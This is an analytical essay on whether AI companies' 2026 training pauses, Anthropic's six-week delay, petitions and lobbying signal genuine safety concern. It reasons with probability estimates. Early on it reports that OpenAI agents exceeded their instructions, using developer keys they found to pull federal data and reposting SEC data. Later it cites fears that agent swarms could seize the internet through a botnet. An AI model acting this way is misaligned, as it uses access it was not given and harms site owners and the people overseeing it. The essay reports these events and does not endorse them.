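The second pause followed another embarrassment. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that on September 25 OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, they found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, all of which turned out to be public. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Within hours of the disclosure, OpenAI halted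 training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

OpenAI has since resumed frontier AI training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had tightened its security controls and cut off internet access during training.

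Pausing that month may also have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it looked. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much of its computing capacity. Chips that aren't training a model can often serve paying customers, though this doesn't show that OpenAI paused to free up chips.

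Suppose 90% of worried companies and 75% of unworried ones would have paused after incidents like these. Either pause alone should then raise a 50% estimate that the company is worried to only about 55%. The second pause adds less than the first because the same motives probably lay behind both.

Anthropic's conduct in August shows why simply counting pauses can mislead. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Axios described OpenAI as having "blinked first", a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Judged by pauses alone, OpenAI would have seemed the more worried company in August and Anthropic in November. A simpler explanation for August is that OpenAI had just had the worse accident.

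### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need. If it isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

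Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. That makes it better evidence of concern than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic wasn't responding to a recent accident. But the company still needed to repair its reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself.

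The delay came with other measures:

- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.
- It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch people trying to misuse them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that some launches slipped as a result.
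- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Ortutay reported that the evaluation group METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work equals about three months of work in 2025.

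The effect of the other measures on the company's progress is harder to estimate. Engineers who specialize in pretraining have less to do while there is no pretraining, so lending some of them to the security team for a few weeks would slow other work very little. Moving senior people permanently would slow it much more. The 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. If he thinks two or three months is about right, fear of falling behind seems to account for most of the difference.

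A company unworried about catastrophe would have done part of this anyway. Stolen weights would let a competitor or a foreign government use an expensive model, so protecting them is good business. Constantin reported that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which any large company would want to do. It is harder to see why an unworried company would delay training its main product to improve alignment, unless it expected the publicity to outweigh the loss of six weeks.

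#### What the share price does to the evidence

Judging by the share price, the announcement was good publicity. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9%. Based on the market value that 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) gave during the day, that rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, about twice what Anthropic had raised in its listing eleven days earlier.

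Costly conduct is evidence of fear only if an unworried company would find it too expensive. The delay made shareholders $190 billion richer in a day, so it doesn't look like a sacrifice.

But Anthropic had to decide before it knew what investors would do. In the earlier example, in which research reduces risk at a steady rate, six more weeks would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe down to about 9.7%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 0.26 to the worried developer and 0.0026 to the unworried one. Only the worried developer would accept a delay with an *expected* commercial loss of 0.1. If investors then unexpectedly rewarded the delay with a gain of 0.5, the decision would be just as strong evidence of the developer's fear.

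Anthropic also had some reason to expect its share price to fall. Earlier that month, investors had worried about its slowing growth, and it had told them that it would lose to its rivals unless AI helped it build better AI. But Anthropic announced the delay after the listing, so a fall would have hurt employees and made it more expensive to raise money later without reducing what the company had already raised. Announcing the same delay two weeks before the listing would have been much riskier.

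It is also unclear whether the shares rose because investors approved of the delay. 金融界 attributed the rise to rumors that Anthropic's recurring revenue had beaten expectations in November, and to an analyst's expectation that it had grown about 10% since October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq gained 1.45% the same day and that chip companies' shares also rose. Rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption may also have excited some investors.

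The shares were also rising before anyone announced a delay. On the previous trading day, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, nearly five times as much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). At that ratio, they would have gained about 7% on Monday, leaving nine percentage points for the delay, the revenue rumors and everything else. One day's trading is a poor basis for this estimate, and nobody can say how much of the nine points came from the delay.

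So the rise weakens the case that the delay was expensive, but it doesn't show that the delay was insincere. It should have a larger effect on how readers interpret the next delay, at Anthropic or elsewhere, because executives now have a reason to hope that investors will approve. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is worried, and that 40% of worried companies and 15% of unworried ones would have announced this delay without knowing how the market would react. The announcement should then raise the reader's estimate to 73%. If companies expected investors to approve, perhaps 50% of worried ones and 40% of unworried ones would announce a delay, and the estimate should rise to only 56%.

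January will be a better test, because by then a rival may have released a stronger model and Anthropic will know more about what it loses by waiting. If Anthropic extended the delay under those conditions, especially if its shares were falling, the decision would be much harder to explain without real concern.

### Offers that depend on others

Anthropic could delay its own training without anyone's permission, but most of what AI companies offered in 2026 would happen only if their rivals or governments acted first.

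Employees made the first big offer on July 28, when more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI if that became necessary. Its main claim, as quoted in The AI Daily Brief, was that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace."

Amodei signed it, along with several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI had pointed to the same need the month before.

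The petition doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, so Amodei gave up very little by signing it. An unworried chief executive could have signed it to please his staff. Fortune (2026) observed that two leading companies now seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. The signature of Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, is probably better evidence of worry than Amodei's. Zhao works for Mark Zuckerberg, who has generally played down the danger, so Zhao had less to gain at work by signing.

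Amodei's September essay was more specific and gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought the Hugging Face attack was a warning. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

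Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take by itself. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies raises legal problems and would need government support.

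Bringing in evaluators before seeking an agreement to slow down makes sense for a worried developer, because nobody will trust such an agreement without some way of checking that others are complying. It also suits an unworried developer, because working with evaluators means giving up some privacy and staff time, while the later steps, which could require large sacrifices, depend on people who may never agree.

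#### How the other companies replied

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at an OpenAI staff meeting. What an executive tells employees can be better evidence than what he tells the public, but remarks to a whole company rarely stay private, and these soon reached Bloomberg.

After the essay, Altman publicly supported pacing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift toward safety to have a cost, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He was candid about the cost, but a company that wasn't worried about AI would want the public's confidence just as much. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that Altman backed safety evaluations,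 independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call, without naming a model they would delay. Google DeepMind's conduct since then hasn't made its position much clearer. On November 29, according to Constantin, it credited AI's self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. In his second essay, published the next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit how quickly companies could use AI in that way. Google DeepMind may be doing it carefully, but it was willing to advertise it.

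Later in September, after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. After that, a company could offer to slow down under a government plan with little risk that there would be one. Amodei and Altman took slightly more risk when they made such offers earlier that month, though the administration's dislike of binding rules was already well known.

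Both companies now also say more clearly what they don't want. Five months after Anthropic's offer of a joint pause, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A developer who raced only because of rivals would also call a pause infeasible, since that is a claim about what other people would do. But Amodei also called it undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Someone who gives both reasons wants the benefits as well as fearing his rivals, so he might not stop even if those rivals disappeared.

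OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day as Amodei's second essay, takes a similar position. It says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The table shows which of these measures had any hold on a company at the start of December 2026.

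| Measure | Whom it binds now | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' petition | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise | Give outside experts roughly an employee's access |
| Common pace for companies in democracies | Nobody | Nothing until companies and governments agree |
| Limits agreed with China | Nobody | Nothing until governments agree |
| Delay in training the next model | Anthropic, by its own decision | Wait until at least January |
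| 14-day wait | Anthropic, as an experiment | Keep a new frontier model out of research on its successors |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, by law | Publish their safety practices |

Anthropic could abandon its other voluntary commitments at any time, as it did its promise to pause. Only SB 53 has the force of law, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### Lobbying on state and federal law

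A company's stance on a proposed law can be better evidence of its views than its voluntary promises, because a law would still apply after the company changed its mind. The first serious test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm.

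OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Meta's opposition is easy to explain, since Zuckerberg didn't claim that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's is harder to explain, because Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and told Congress that the government should license powerful AI. OpenAI's stated objection was that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. A company worried about catastrophe could sincerely hold those views. Google's opposition raises a similar question because Hassabis had signed the same statement,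 though he runs Google's AI laboratory and not the parent company that lobbies.

If OpenAI opposed the state law only because it wanted a federal one, it should afterwards have asked for a strong federal law. Instead, in March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI rules and proposed replacing them with a voluntary arrangement between companies and the federal government. It seems to have wanted fewer rules more than better ones. If 40% of worried companies and 80% of unworried ones would have taken both positions, a reader who thought it 50% likely that OpenAI's leaders were worried should lower that estimate to 33%. OpenAI now supports independent auditors and shared standards. Its leaders may have become more worried since the summer of 2026, or they may have decided that they could no longer defend the old position in public.

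Anthropic has a more consistent record on state law. It endorsed SB 53, the weaker California law that passed in 2025. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company has supported recent state laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, and that disclosure alone is no longer enough.

SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act are evidence against critics' suspicion that Anthropic uses regulation to keep out smaller competitors. According to Lawfare, Amodei cites both laws as examples of sparing small companies, because some of their provisions apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which Anthropic now earns in a little over two days. Startups reply that the exemption doesn't really free them from extra compliance work, so the critics may still be partly right.

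The laws are also easy for Anthropic to obey. A company that already publishes long risk reports loses little if the law requires them, and may gain if its rivals must publish them too. Anthropic's support is therefore mild evidence of concern, perhaps enough to raise the estimated probability that it is concerned from 50% to 55 or 60%.

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a stricter test. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI rules without replacing them. Many AI companies would have welcomed that, but Amodei publicly fought it. In its June policy, Anthropic said Congress should not override state safety laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposed framework.

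Anthropic's leaked draft bill is hard to reconcile with that position, and it deserves extra weight because the company wasn't writing it for the public. Anthropic said the draft was incomplete, as legislative drafts often are, but it is still a reason to give the company somewhat less credit for opposing preemption in 2025.

In November Amodei again argued publicly that states should be free to go further than a federal law. He also wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm. That position could be expensive for his own company. Large companies often accept regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits, and one that wasn't worried about catastrophe would have little reason to turn that protection down in advance.

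The companies differ more sharply in their election spending. In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favored light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up political groups of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

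Brockman was spending his own money, so the spending doesn't show what Altman thinks. But it is strong evidence about Brockman's own views, even though he had once written that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He might reply that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies without making anyone safer. Even so, someone still very frightened could have found a better use for the money than opposing the legislator who wrote a law that mostly requires companies to explain their precautions.

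Anthropic's $20 million donation was tiny compared with what it raised in November, so it was hardly a sacrifice. But the company made it in the same month that it gave up its promise to pause even if other developers did not. A developer that thought restraint was pointless unless it applied to everybody might well have done both, while one that had stopped worrying would have had no obvious reason to fund candidates who wanted to regulate it.
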